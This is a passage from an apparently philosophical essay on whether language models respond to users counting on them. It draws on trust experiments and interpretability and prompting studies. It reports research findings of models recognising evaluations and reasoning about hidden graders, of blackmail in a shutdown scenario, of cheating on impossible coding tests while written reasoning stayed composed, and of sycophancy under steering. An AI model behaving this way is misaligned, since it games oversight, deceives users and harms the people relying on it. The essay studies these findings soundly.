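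Dictators rolled in 69% of cases when they faced the person they had chatted with, and in 54% when they faced someone new. They thought the recipients' expectations were nearly the same in both cases, 0.76 and 0.71 on a scale from zero to one. Vanberg then divided the cases by who had promised what.

| Dictator's own message | Recipient | What the dictator thought the recipient expected (0 to 1) | Dictators who rolled |
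|---|---|---|---|
| Promised to roll | Same partner | 0.80 | 73% |
| Promised to roll | New partner with another's promise | 0.76 | 54% |
| Promised to roll | New partner without a promise | 0.62 | 52% |
| No promise | Same partner | 0.60 | 52% |
| No promise | New partner with another's promise | 0.70 | 54% |
| No promise | New partner without a promise | 0.58 | 56% |

Dictators rolled much more often only when they faced the person they had made a promise to. Among dictators switched to a new recipient, those whose recipient had a promise from someone else rolled in 159 of 294 cases (54%), and the others in 48 of 90 (53%), although the dictators thought that recipients with a promise expected more. Vanberg concluded that people want to keep their word for its own sake.

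Vanberg's evidence has two limits. The same students decided several times in each session, so he treated each of his six sessions as a single observation, and six observations could easily be too few to detect a small effect of expectations. The more serious limit, for Jones's purposes, is that his recipients had given nothing up. In Charness and Dufwenberg's game, *A* turns down a guaranteed 5 dollars because she hopes that *B* will roll. Vanberg's recipients had expectations, but they were not counting on the dictator. His results suggest that people are not much moved by an expectation that somebody else created, but they leave open how people respond to someone who has made a sacrifice because she is counting on them.

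Vanberg's results also leave open why the promise mattered. It may have been a reason in its own right, or it may have been what Jones calls an enabling condition, which let the recipient's expectation count as a reason for the dictator. Suppose a man has promised to fetch a friend from the airport and then learns that she is already in a taxi home. He will probably stay at home, and nobody will accuse him of breaking his word. This suggests that his promise mattered largely because she was counting on him, though one could reply that he only promised to fetch her if she still needed a lift. Vanberg's experiment cannot settle this, because he did not vary what recipients expected when they faced the dictator who had made them a promise. He could have done so by telling some of these dictators that their recipient had not believed the promise.

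More than a quarter of the dictators who faced the person they had promised kept the money, for a gain of 4 euros. So a language model could be as responsive as people are without responding to a user's dependence every time. But a 73% rate of promise-keeping could mean that some people nearly always keep their promises and others rarely do, whereas a rate measured by sending the same message to one model many times describes a single system. A model that let down one user in four might resemble the average of many people while being less dependable than most of them.

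### Guilt and Jones's test

Even if guilt aversion explains some of this behaviour, it may not meet Jones's condition. Charness and Dufwenberg describe people who try to live up to others' expectations to avoid guilt. Read literally, this means *B* shares the money for his own peace of mind, and *A*'s expectation matters to him only because it tells him how bad he would feel if he kept it.

Jones's test for directness would remove that incentive, for example by offering *B*, before he chooses, a harmless pill that would prevent him from feeling any guilt about this decision. If he only wants to avoid the feeling, he will take the pill and keep the money. Many people would think that taking the pill was itself shabby, because what they mind is leaving *A* with nothing. Their tendency to feel guilty may explain why they care that she is counting on them, but her counting on them is still their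 reason. The formula fits both kinds of person equally well, because θ measures how much it matters to *B* that *A* falls short, not why it matters.

The experiments remove some other incentives. In Charness and Dufwenberg's game, *A* could not find out what *B* had done, so *B* is unlikely to have acted from fear of her anger. Other economists later repeated the experiment with a double-blind procedure, to rule out a wish to impress the experimenters, and their data were statistically indistinguishable from the original results. But in a related experiment, people cooperated about 10% more when the other player could see whether they had chosen selfishly. Some people apparently cooperate because they might be found out, a motive that would fail Jones's test, but the cooperation that remains when a selfish choice is hidden needs another explanation.

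Someone who only wants to avoid guilt has a motive to avoid learning what others expect of him. Vanberg's dictators could have left their new recipients' messages unread, but they opened them in 96% of cases. This is only weak evidence against wilful ignorance, because reading was free, people are curious, and dictators may have hoped to find that nobody had made a promise.

Guilt aversion also differs from Jones's condition because it is a response to what others expect, not to their dependence. Suppose a man's only way home from hospital is a lift from his forgetful cousin. He is counting on her, but after years of disappointment he may hardly expect her to come. In the formula, a low expectation means little guilt, so she has less reason to turn up than if he had been confident. For Jones, his dependence should still move her, and it would be perverse if people had less reason to help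 those who had been let down most often.

### Varying only the dependence

When the student in the café asks a stranger to watch her laptop, he learns whose it is, starts paying attention to it, and gives his word. He may also feel flattered. Each of these could make him more likely to stop a thief even if her dependence meant nothing to him. Vanberg's switch is useful because it changed which promise the dictator faced while leaving the recipient's expectations almost the same. Testing Jones's condition would require the opposite, keeping the promise fixed and changing only how much the other person is counting on it.

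An experimenter could have every dictator make the same promise and then vary what they are told about the recipient's position. Some dictators would learn that the recipient turned down a sure payment because of the promise and will get nothing unless they roll. Others would learn that she turned it down but that the experimenters will make up her loss whatever they do. If both groups roll equally often, they are probably just keeping their word. If the first group rolls more often, they may be responding to the recipient's dependence, but they may also feel sorry for anyone about to go home with nothing.

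A third recipient would help to separate these possibilities. She needs the money as much as the first recipient does and will also get nothing unless the dictator rolls, but she isn't counting on anybody, because she never received the message and doesn't know that her payment depends on anyone's choice. Someone moved only by need would treat the two alike. If dictators who had made the same promise rolled more often for the recipient who knew about it and had given something up because of it, that would be evidence that people respond to being counted on as well as to need. The experimenter would also have to check that dictators weren't just more willing to keep a promise that had reached the other person. Researchers need to take the same precautions when they test a language model by adding a sentence saying that someone is relying on it.

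## Recognising that someone is counting on the system

The stranger in the café knows that the student is counting on him because she told him. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, the trustworthy person's disposition becomes active when someone is counting on her and not otherwise, so she often has to notice that someone is counting on her without being told.

### What recognition takes

According to Jones, rivers anticipate nothing, dogs anticipate what other dogs will do, and human beings can also take into account that someone else's plan depends on what they themselves will do. Jones thinks this last ability requires a theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs, intentions and expectations to others.

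A program could handle the visa letter at any of these levels. It might simply produce more careful text whenever its input contained "tomorrow" or "relying". It might predict that the woman will file the letter. Or it might register that she will file it *because* she assumes that the check has caught any mistakes. We can tell these apart by having her add that an immigration lawyer will go through the letter tonight. She still files tomorrow, but she now depends much less on the chatbot's answer. A system that recognises dependence should register the difference, even though her message still contains all the words that would trigger a system responding only to signs of urgency.

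Jones describes two ways of getting this wrong. People who are too ready to think that others are counting on them become "officious and meddlesome". People who are not ready enough let others down, and are surprised to hear that anyone was counting on them. A chatbot makes the first mistake if it answers a request for a birthday rhyme with advice to consult a professional, and the second if it treats the visa letter as a style exercise.

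You can also know that someone is counting on you and be mistaken about what for. Jones points out that people rarely count on each other for one precise act. More often they hope you will help with some loosely specified project. The woman asked for a "check", which could mean a spelling check, but she wants her application to succeed. Understanding this usually takes a general social ability, and Jones thinks it can be hard to be trustworthy for someone from a very different culture, because you may be willing to respond but not know when or how. For example, someone who grew up thinking direct requests are rude may write "whenever you have a moment" about a form that is due at noon.

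Jones allows that a trustworthy person may sometimes misjudge whether someone is counting on them. How many such mistakes are acceptable depends partly on how common serious dependence is. If 100 of every 1,000 messages come from people who will act on the answer without checking it, a model might correctly identify 90 of them and wrongly flag a tenth of the other 900. It would then treat 180 people as counting on it, and half of them wouldn't be. These mistakes matter little if the model only rereads those people's messages, but they matter more if it lectures them or refuses to answer.

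### Dependence that a user states or leaves unsaid

Reliance is easiest to recognise when the user states it. The model still has to identify who is being relied on. "I am relying on you" and "my employer is relying on me" both contain "relying on", but only the first describes reliance on the chatbot.

Most people don't announce their dependence, so a model has to infer it. One way to find out whether it does is to look at its internal activity while it reads. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method for this at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A language model computes in layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers measured how a small change to *h* affects the model's final layer, now and later in the text, and averaged the effect over a thousand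 texts. The result is a matrix J for each layer. Apart from a rescaling step, they then compute

scores = W · J · h

where W is the model's own table for turning its final state into a score for every word, or fragment of a word. The highest scores give a list of words that the model is disposed to produce at some point, even if it never does. They call the method the Jacobian lens.

They used it on a message from a user who has taken Tylenol and writes that all the pain is gone. The dose is a standard 1,000 milligrams in one version and a dangerous 8,000 in the other. They read the list of top words at "is" in "all my pain is gone", before the user had asked for anything. In the finished assistant, the top words included "safe" for the smaller dose and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the larger. Before post-training, the same model's top words were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both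 doses. In nine other messages, users mentioned a bereavement in passing while asking about something practical. Words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked high while the finished assistant was still reading the message, and lower in the earlier model, although both went on to offer condolences.

These sets of examples are small, and the researchers chose the words they looked for. Still, they show that a model can assess a user's situation beyond what the user has spelled out, and that post-training makes this happen sooner. But seeing that a person is in danger is different from seeing that she is counting on you. In the imagined experiment with three recipients, a dictator could pity a recipient who had never heard of him and so was not counting on him. A better test for Jones's purposes would compare the model's state as it reads the versions of the visa message with and without the lawyer.

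Sometimes the person with most at stake doesn't write the message. Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot for the maximum dose of a drug for a child who weighs 12 kilos. The doctor is counting on the answer. The child's parents are counting on the doctor, and if they don't know she consulted a chatbot, they aren't counting on it by Jones's definition. The child still matters here, because the doctor is counting on the chatbot to help her avoid harming her patient. A system that took the message for a pharmacology quiz question would miss this even if it gave the right dose.

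### False claims and old conversations

A user who says she is relying on an answer may be lying, perhaps to get a better one. Jones writes that a person is not trustworthy if she acts when she mistakenly thinks someone is counting on her. Read strictly, this would mean that anyone could make a trustworthy person untrustworthy by lying to her. A more plausible test is whether her beliefs about who is counting on her are generally accurate and follow the evidence.

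Friends have a lot of such evidence. They know each other's history, and can hear a voice shake or see a packed suitcase. A chatbot often has only a few paragraphs from a stranger, though it may still register that something doesn't fit. In one of Anthropic's audits, an automated auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results saying that the company had closed its interpretability team. When Gurnee and colleagues applied their lens to the model's state at that point, "fake", "injection" and "fraud" dominated the list of words the lens produced. The model's reply didn't mention the results, so a model can register that a text is fabricated without telling the user. A made-up filing date would be much harder to spot, since the rest of the message might not contradict it.

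A chatbot will therefore often be unsure whether a claim of reliance is true, but it can usually act sensibly without finding out. Rereading the letter wastes almost no effort if the deadline turns out not to exist. When the claim would lead the chatbot to provide something it otherwise withholds, a mistake is more serious, and it is worth asking for better evidence.

Dependence can also outlast a conversation. Suppose the woman explained last week that she had no lawyer and would file on Friday, and on Thursday night she opens a new chat and writes only "one last look?" Talking to her does not in itself update the model. Some chatbots store notes about earlier conversations and add them to the text the model reads, but without such notes the model has no way of knowing what she told it. She may reasonably feel that she has already explained, and she is let down whatever the model would have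 done had it known. Notes can cause the opposite mistake if she filed a month ago and the chatbot still treats every question about her visa as urgent.

Something similar can happen within one long conversation. When Gurnee and colleagues had a model read a list of unrelated words, only about six showed up in the lens at a time, and earlier ones dropped out. The model can still retrieve them by looking back at its state at any previous point in the text. But a deadline mentioned forty messages ago may not affect the answer unless something makes the model retrieve it.

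### When the user may be a test

Researchers who study how chatbots respond to reliance write many prompts in which a user falsely claims to rely on the answer, for example to file something tomorrow. A model that was very good at recognising dependence might also recognise that nobody is relying on its answers to these prompts.

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports a finding by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and could often tell exactly what they were for. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, and OpenAI reported that this awareness can grow during training. They followed OpenAI's o3 through a stage of training that rewarded success at tasks and came before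 any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which the model's written reasoning showed awareness of such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On tests of capability it stayed at zero.

In a March 2026 follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI looked at the model's broader habit of reasoning about how someone might be grading or monitoring it. This became more common on both kinds of test. On an impossible coding task, for example, the model speculated about hidden tests that might run after it submitted its work. Such reasoning was rare in ordinary use, appearing in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with the coding tool Codex and about 0.03% of sampled assistant turns in ChatGPT.

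Those rates include only what the models wrote. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six openly available models wrote with their internal activity. They took 16 pairs of short prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and calculated the average difference in the model's internal state between the two. This gave them a direction along which they could place any other prompt. They tested it on real users' messages and on questions from an honesty benchmark. At the best layer of every model, the direction ranked a random message and a random benchmark question in the right order more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a modest success, and at several layers the method did worse than guessing.

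The models hardly ever mentioned being tested. Another language model, acting as judge, found no sign of such awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty questions. The prompts that looked most like tests in the models' internal activity were not the ones that drew comments. For four of the six models, a direction chosen at random tracked the judge's scores more closely than the real one did. Yet when the researchers pushed the internal states of three of the models towards the evaluator end of the direction, those models wrote about being tested more often. So asking a model whether anyone is really counting on it would be a poor way to find out what distinction its internal activity reflects.

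Gurnee and colleagues found that whether a model recognises a situation as a test can affect what it does. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it stated in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. When the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from its internal activity, it stated this in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still declined on ethical grounds in most of the altered runs, so recognising the test explained only part of its good behaviour.

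This makes tests of reliance hard to interpret. A model that takes no more trouble over an invented user with a deadline than over one without may be indifferent to dependence, or it may have recognised that nobody depends on the answer. Extra trouble is also ambiguous, because a model that has identified a test may be careful for the grader's sake. Even in a test, the researcher is counting on the model, because her conclusions assume that it behaves as it normally would. But she needs it to be typical, while the invented user wants her dates checked, and these can require different behaviour.

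For actual users, the more serious mistake is taking a real request for a test. A short letter with two conflicting dates and a sentence about relying on the answer looks a lot like something a researcher would write. If the model takes the woman for a test, it will treat her as someone who isn't counting on it, and she will file with the wrong date.

### Whether a representation can be a thought

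Jones's definition refers to *the thought that* you are counting on someone. A user's deadline may affect a model's internal state without producing anything we should call such a thought. Gurnee and colleagues offer a way to tell the difference. They argue that the patterns their lens picks out work somewhat like what neuroscientists call a global workspace, a limited store whose contents are available to many brain processes at once, so that a person can report them and reason with them.

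For example, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens, and when they replaced its pattern with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They also split the model's patterns for various concepts into the part that the lens can express and the rest. The first part accounted for only 6 or 7% of the variation. Yet swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

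The rest of a model's activity also affects its output, but isn't reportable. The researchers showed a model a passage set in the past and asked it either to predict the next word or to say when the events took place. It used the past tense correctly when predicting, but the word "past" appeared in the lens only when they asked about the time. A model might respond to urgency the way it responds to tense, by writing a little more carefully after "tomorrow" without representing the woman's dependence in a form it can use for anything else. That would fall short of recognition, because someone who recognises that another person is counting on her can also work out which mistakes would hurt most, whether to ask a question, and whether to suggest a second reader.

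The thought "she is counting on me" also has a structure, in which someone counts on someone else for something. The lens shows only a list of words. Gurnee and colleagues admit that a reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" leaves out how the concepts fit together. Similarly, "relying", "letter" and "tomorrow" would fit the woman's dependence on the chatbot and her employer's dependence on her equally well. Earlier work they cite found that a model uses the same internal directions for an emotion whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or a character in a story, so finding worry in a model's state doesn't show whose worry it is.

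This may be a limit of the method rather than the model. When asked directly, chatbots can usually say who in a letter relies on whom, but it is less clear whether they use that information when they are only checking dates. An experimenter could test this by writing pairs of messages that use the same words but reverse who depends on whom, and seeing whether the model's state and its checking change accordingly.

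If they did, Jones's account would give little ground for denying that the model recognises the dependence. She doesn't require trustworthy people to put the thought into words, and a consideration is a reason for someone because of the role it plays in her deliberation. Some philosophers will say that a thought needs a conscious subject. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether their models experience anything. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on that work, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the question. A person can recognise that somebody is counting on her without knowing what consciousness is, but this doesn't show that she could do so without being conscious.

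Recognition also has to affect what the system does, and the evidence on this is mixed. Gurnee and colleagues trained a small Claude model to write about honesty and other principles whenever someone interrupted it to ask for reflection. Its reports on its own work became more honest even when nobody interrupted, and its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed the patterns for words such as "ethical" that the training had added, the score rose to 0.22. In another experiment, they wrote the opening of a model's reply, committing it to an option it had earlier rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent in the lens, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option. Similarly, a model could register that the woman is counting on its check and still return her letter with both dates in it.

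## Whether stated reliance changes what a model does

Comparing a model's answers to the visa letter with and without the sentence about relying on the check is not enough to show whether being relied on changes what the model does. The extra words could change the answers regardless of their meaning.

### Defining the effect

The remedy is to add a sentence to both versions. As before, *m* is the letter with its request and *r* is the reliance sentence, here "I am relying on you because I file tomorrow". Let *n* be a neutral sentence of the same length, such as "I typed this letter in the kitchen this morning". If *q* is a score for the quality of an answer, the effect of stated reliance is

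Δ = E[q | m + r] − E[q | m + n]

where E stands for the average over many answers to the same message. If Δ is positive, the model does better work on average for the user who says she is relying on it.

Much depends on what *q* measures. Stated reliance might change an answer's tone, making it warmer or more reassuring. Or it might change the substance, such as whether the model finds the mistake, how much it checks, and whether it admits what it doesn't know. Suppose a researcher collects 100 answers to each version of the visa message and gets the results below. I have invented all the numbers.

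| Invented results | Neutral sentence | Reliance sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that report the conflicting dates | 62 | 65 |
| Answers that admit the model can't confirm the current visa rules | 40 | 22 |
| Answers that wish the user luck | 8 | 71 |
| Average mark from human raters, out of 5 | 3.6 | 4.2 |

If *q* is the raters' mark, Δ is 0.6, but the raters may just have liked the good wishes. If *q* is the share of answers that report the conflicting dates, Δ is 3 percentage points. That difference could easily be chance, because two batches of 100 answers would differ by 7 points or more nearly a third of the time even if the model treated both messages alike. The researcher would need several thousand answers to each version to detect a real difference of 3 points. The 18-point fall in admitted uncertainty is probably not chance, and it leaves the woman worse off because she gets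 less warning about what the model couldn't check.

The researcher should also include some letters without mistakes, because a model that reports more errors after reading about a deadline may only be raising more false alarms.

### Prompts that say the answer matters

Several experiments have told models that their answers are important, which is close to stating reliance. In the best known, *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) added 11 sentences to the instructions they gave six models. One was "This is very important to my career". Others encouraged the model to believe in its abilities or asked whether it was sure. They reported relative improvements of 8% on Instruction Induction, a set of fairly simple tasks, and 115% on harder tasks from BIG-Bench.

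Both figures match the average gain from picking, for each task, whichever of the 11 sentences worked best. On the simple tasks, with instructions written by people and no worked examples, average accuracy was 51.65% without an added sentence and 55.24% with the best one. Averaged over all 11 sentences, it was 51.98%, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 80.75% to 78.96%. Picking the best sentence afterwards produces a gain even if none of them has any effect. If chance typically shifts each score by 2 points, the best of 11 will look about 3 points better than the original on average. The 115% is so large mostly because the models had scored only 2.39 with machine-written instructions, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is expert performance.

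Li and colleagues also tested the sentences on TruthfulQA, 817 questions designed to elicit false answers from models. With the career sentence, the share of ChatGPT's answers that were truthful rose from 75% to 83%, and the share that were informative rose from 53% to 66%. Vicuna, a smaller open model, went from 77% truthful to 97%, but its share of informative answers fell from 32% to zero. A noncommittal answer can count as truthful, but it wouldn't help someone filing a visa application.

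In a separate test, 106 people, most of them students, rated GPT-4's answers to 30 questions for quality, truthfulness and responsibility. Their ratings were 10.9% higher on average when the prompt included an emotional sentence. The plain prompt did better on only two questions. On one of those, the answer to the emotional prompt used words such as "completely" where the answer to the plain prompt used "generally". Li and colleagues suggest that stressing the question's importance may have led the model to use more definite language. More definite language matters to the woman with the visa letter, because a confident answer gives her less reason to ask somebody else.

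Later tests found much less. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School (2025) tried the career sentence alongside threats and offers of money. They were testing the popular belief that models tend to do better if you threaten them, which they illustrate with a remark by Google co-founder Sergey Brin. They asked five models 198 doctoral-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, each 25 times per condition, and found no meaningful overall effect. On the science questions, the career sentence made a statistically significant difference for only one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and that difference was 4 percentage points. Across all the sentences and models, 5 of 40 comparisons on those questions were significant, when chance alone would produce about 2. In one of the five, the model had replied to a made-up email in the prompt instead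 of answering the question.

Accuracy on single questions sometimes rose by as much as 36 points or fell by as much as 35. Meincke and colleagues conclude that the effects are real but unpredictable. However, with only 25 trials per condition, a model that gets a question right half the time will differ by about 35 points or more between two identical conditions in over 1% of comparisons. With hundreds of questions, some of the largest swings are probably due to chance.

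A threat to report the model to the personnel department isn't a statement of reliance, and Jones would not count an improvement that came from fear as a response to someone's dependence. The career sentence comes closer, but in it the user says only that the answer matters to her, not that she is counting on the model for it.

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used prompts closer to what an anxious user might write. They put a short first-person sentence expressing one of six emotions before questions from six standard tests. One of the fear sentences was "I'm absolutely terrified of making the wrong decision here." In most cases accuracy barely changed. On medical exam questions, changing "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid" made little further difference.

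The study had no neutral sentence, but a happy sentence of about the same length can serve as the comparison. On school maths problems, all four models were less accurate with the fear sentence than with the happy one, by between 0.05 and 1.57 percentage points. Differences that small could easily be chance. Rewording the maths problem itself lowered accuracy more, by between 2 and 4 points for each model in the versions that expressed fear.

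The results varied most on a test of everyday social reasoning, where the same emotion could help one model and hurt another. Zhao and colleagues then trained a small program to choose an emotional sentence for each question, which gave more reliable gains than using the same emotion throughout. These gains are hard to see as a response to the user, because a person's emotions wouldn't change so sharply from one exam question to the next.

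Higher stakes have sometimes changed the substance of models' answers for the worse. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports that Jackson and colleagues (2025) found models less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. If this carries over to visas, a woman who writes that she is panicking about a refusal may be less likely to learn how likely a refusal is.

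Exam questions are a poor place to look for extra care, because rereading a question won't supply a fact the model doesn't know. A better experiment would use documents with planted errors that a second reading may well catch, such as a wrong date in a letter, and sentences that say who is relying on whom. It could also borrow from *Artificial Effort* (2026), which studies whether models respond to a verbal offer of pay that they will never receive. *Artificial Effort* varies the offer and a request to simulate human behaviour independently, so each model works with and without each. The same design would show whether a model takes more care over a user's letter only when asked to act like a person.

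### Emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how a model handles what is at stake for a user. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for the internal patterns that correspond to emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write short stories about a character feeling that emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. The instructions ruled out the emotion word and its synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through what characters did, said and thought.

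They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal state from the fiftieth word fragment onwards. For fear, for example, they computed

v(afraid) = average state over the stories about fear − average state over all the emotions

They also removed the patterns that explained most of the variation in emotionally neutral dialogues. The result, an emotion vector, is a direction in the model's internal activity. They measured how active it is at some point in a new text by how closely the model's state there lines up with it.

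The vectors responded to situations as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user claimed to have taken Tylenol for back pain. The researchers varied only the number of milligrams and measured the vectors just before the model began its reply. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to life-threatening levels, and the "calm" vector became less active. The researchers also tested a message like the one Gurnee and colleagues put through the Jacobian lens, from a user who feels great after a safe or a dangerous dose. The early layers showed no clear difference between the doses, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous one. The user wasn't frightened, so the difference reflects how the model assessed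 the situation.

The Tylenol test comes close to the ideal comparison, because the two messages are the same length and differ only in what is at stake. But it measures the model's internal activity and doesn't directly measure whether the advice improved. It also varies how much danger the user is in rather than how much she is counting on the model.

The study also tested trust more directly. The researchers described 64 activities and asked the model which of two it would prefer, for every pair in both orders, 4,032 questions in all. They then calculated Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, from its choices. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables and spreadsheets scored 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. On the usual chess scale, the 1,091-point gap between the first two means the model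 would choose being trusted about 530 times for each time it chose formatting data.

The score is weaker evidence for Jones's condition than it seems, because the model was choosing between descriptions and nobody had trusted it with anything. A model could prefer to be trusted and still be unreliable when someone depends on it. The model's preferences were also very similar before post-training, except that the finished model was less inclined towards harmful tasks. So its preference for being trusted probably comes largely from human writing, in which people are usually pleased to be trusted.

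The researchers then tested whether the emotion vectors affect these choices. The "blissful" vector tended to be more active when the model read about activities with high Elo scores (a correlation of 0.71), and the "hostile" vector less active (−0.74). They then steered the model, adding a vector to its internal state or subtracting it, while it read half of the activities, and left the other half alone. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors they tried, the size of the shift a vector caused closely followed its original correlation with Elo score.

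For a user who depends on the model's honesty, the results for the "loving" vector are more worrying. In eight conversations chosen because the user and the model would be expected to feel differently, the vector was always more active at the start of the reply than at the end of the user's message, even when the user had just called the last answer useless. The model seems to prepare a caring reply whatever the user's mood. When users made very unlikely claims, the vector was most active in the parts of the reply that went along with the claims. Adding the "loving", "happy" or "calm" vector made the model more sycophantic, meaning readier to tell users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy. Subtracting any of the three made it less sycophantic but harsher.

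For example, one user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the model put this down to coincidence and selective memory, and suggested painting something specific and sealing it with a witness. With "loving" added, it described the paintings as a gift and encouraged the user to paint hopeful scenes. With "loving" subtracted, it made much the same arguments as it did without steering, but more bluntly. In this case, more warmth made the answer less truthful. If telling a model that you are relying on it also activates the "loving" vector, the model might answer the woman more kindly but be less likely to tell her the letter needs rewriting. This is a conjecture. The next section considers whether training for approval would have the same effect.

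Pressure can also do harm. The researchers gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5% of the time when they subtracted the "desperate" vector and about 70% of the time when they added it. With the "calm" vector, it cheated about 65% of the time when they subtracted it and about 10% when they added it. Sometimes the model's written reasoning stayed composed even when the added "desperate" vector led it to cheat, so a reader would not have noticed anything wrong. They also tested an early version of the model on a blackmail scenario like the one that Gurnee and colleagues used. It chose blackmail in 22% of runs without steering, 72% with a small amount of "desperate" added, and none with the same amount subtracted.

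A user's panic doesn't necessarily make the model panic. In the eight conversations, the emotion vectors active at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with those active at the start of the reply. The model represents the current speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's, so a frightened user may get a calm answer, which is usually what she needs.

One conversation in the study contains a statement of dependence. A user who has stopped talking to most people says that the model is the first presence that really listens, and adds "I have you." Before post-training, the model thanked the user for their trust and spoke of a special connection, though it also expressed concern about the isolation. The post-trained model was blunter and called the isolation a warning sign. The "loving" and "empathetic" vectors were highly active in both, but post-training had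 moved the model's state away from "elated" and towards "weary" and "gloomy". The study has no matching conversation in which the user depends on the model less, so we can't tell how much the dependence contributed to either reply.

### What the emotion study leaves open

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour modelled on those of people under the influence of an emotion. The model's internal representations of emotion concepts help produce these patterns, but the researchers do not claim that the model feels anything. In its summary, Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance.

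The vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. A woman whose friend has an operation tomorrow keeps worrying while she washes the dishes, but the researchers found no such lasting state in the model. They point out that a language model might not need one, because it can look back at earlier text whenever it needs to. A model without a lasting state could still meet Jones's condition, which requires a person's dependence to make a difference when the time comes to act, but doesn't require anyone to dwell on it in between.

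*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that the study uses "functional" too loosely. According to the paper, Anthropic takes the function of an emotion to be sorting situations and shaping outputs, which is only a small part of what emotions do in living things. The objection seems fair as a point about emotions, but it has less force against the use of the study here, because Jones allows that a person may come through for others even when she feels no kindness towards them.

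The original researchers studied one model, whose inner workings outsiders can't inspect, and drew their vectors from stories the same model wrote. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, a blog post by an independent researcher, notes that they didn't release their code and sets out to repeat the work on the open model Llama 3.1. Other attempts have recovered parts of the result. In Claude, the main axis along which the vectors differ correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two small open models, Apertus and Gemma 4. In Gemma 4, however, the pattern was strong in the early layers and collapsed towards the later ones, whereas in Claude it was stable through most of the model.

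*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed behaviour in every model tested, the smallest of which had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Steering also had odd side effects, such as making a multilingual model switch to Chinese. *The Geometry of Yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduced the arrangement of the vectors in two larger open models. Its method separates tone from substance. A judging model labels each answer once for whether it endorses a false claim and once for whether it is warm, neutral or harsh, so an answer can count as both warm and accurate.

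These replications make it more likely that emotion vectors are a general feature of language models. They don't provide evidence about the preference for being trusted, or about what happens when a user says she is relying on an answer.

### The dilemma about equal effort

Suppose a researcher runs the better experiment, with planted errors and a neutral sentence, and finds that a model catches more wrong dates for users who say they are relying on it. The model would then be doing a worse job for people who said nothing, even though the result seems to support Jones's condition. If the woman hadn't mentioned relying on the check, she would have been more likely to file a letter with the wrong date. People who are comfortable pleading with a chatbot would get better help than people who aren't. If the trick became widely known, everyone would add the sentence, and the model could no longer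 use it to identify the users who depend on it.

If the researcher finds no difference, the model may be like Kant before he learned that his neighbours relied on his walk. It may also already be doing its best for everyone, or be equally careless with everyone.

Responding to dependence isn't always unfair. A nurse who sees a patient with chest pain before one with a sprained ankle doesn't wrong the second patient. Checking an answer takes computing time, and a model that writes out its reasoning before answering can do more or less of it. It makes sense to check more for people who will act on the answer without showing it to anyone else. But it is unfair to reward users for *saying* that they depend on the model when it could already have worked this out.

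We can test this. Let *p* be the probability, given the message, that the user will act on the answer without checking it. A well-designed model would respond to the reliance sentence only so far as it raises *p*. As an invented example, the sentence might raise *p* from 0.8 to 0.95 for a letter that is obviously going to the immigration office, and from 0.1 to 0.9 for a letter that could be a classroom exercise. A model that responds to dependence should therefore show a small Δ on the first letter and a much larger one on the second. If a model reacts only to the word "relying", Δ should be about the same for both.

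The dilemma also assumes that a single scale of quality fits every user. Someone who files tomorrow needs to hear about the wrong date first and has no time to restructure the letter, while someone with a month left may welcome advice on structure. To test whether a model gives people different help or just less of it, a researcher could score each answer against both users' needs. If each answer serves its own user best, the model has adapted to their situations. If the answer to the user who mentioned relying on it is better for both, the model gave the other user worse help than it could have.

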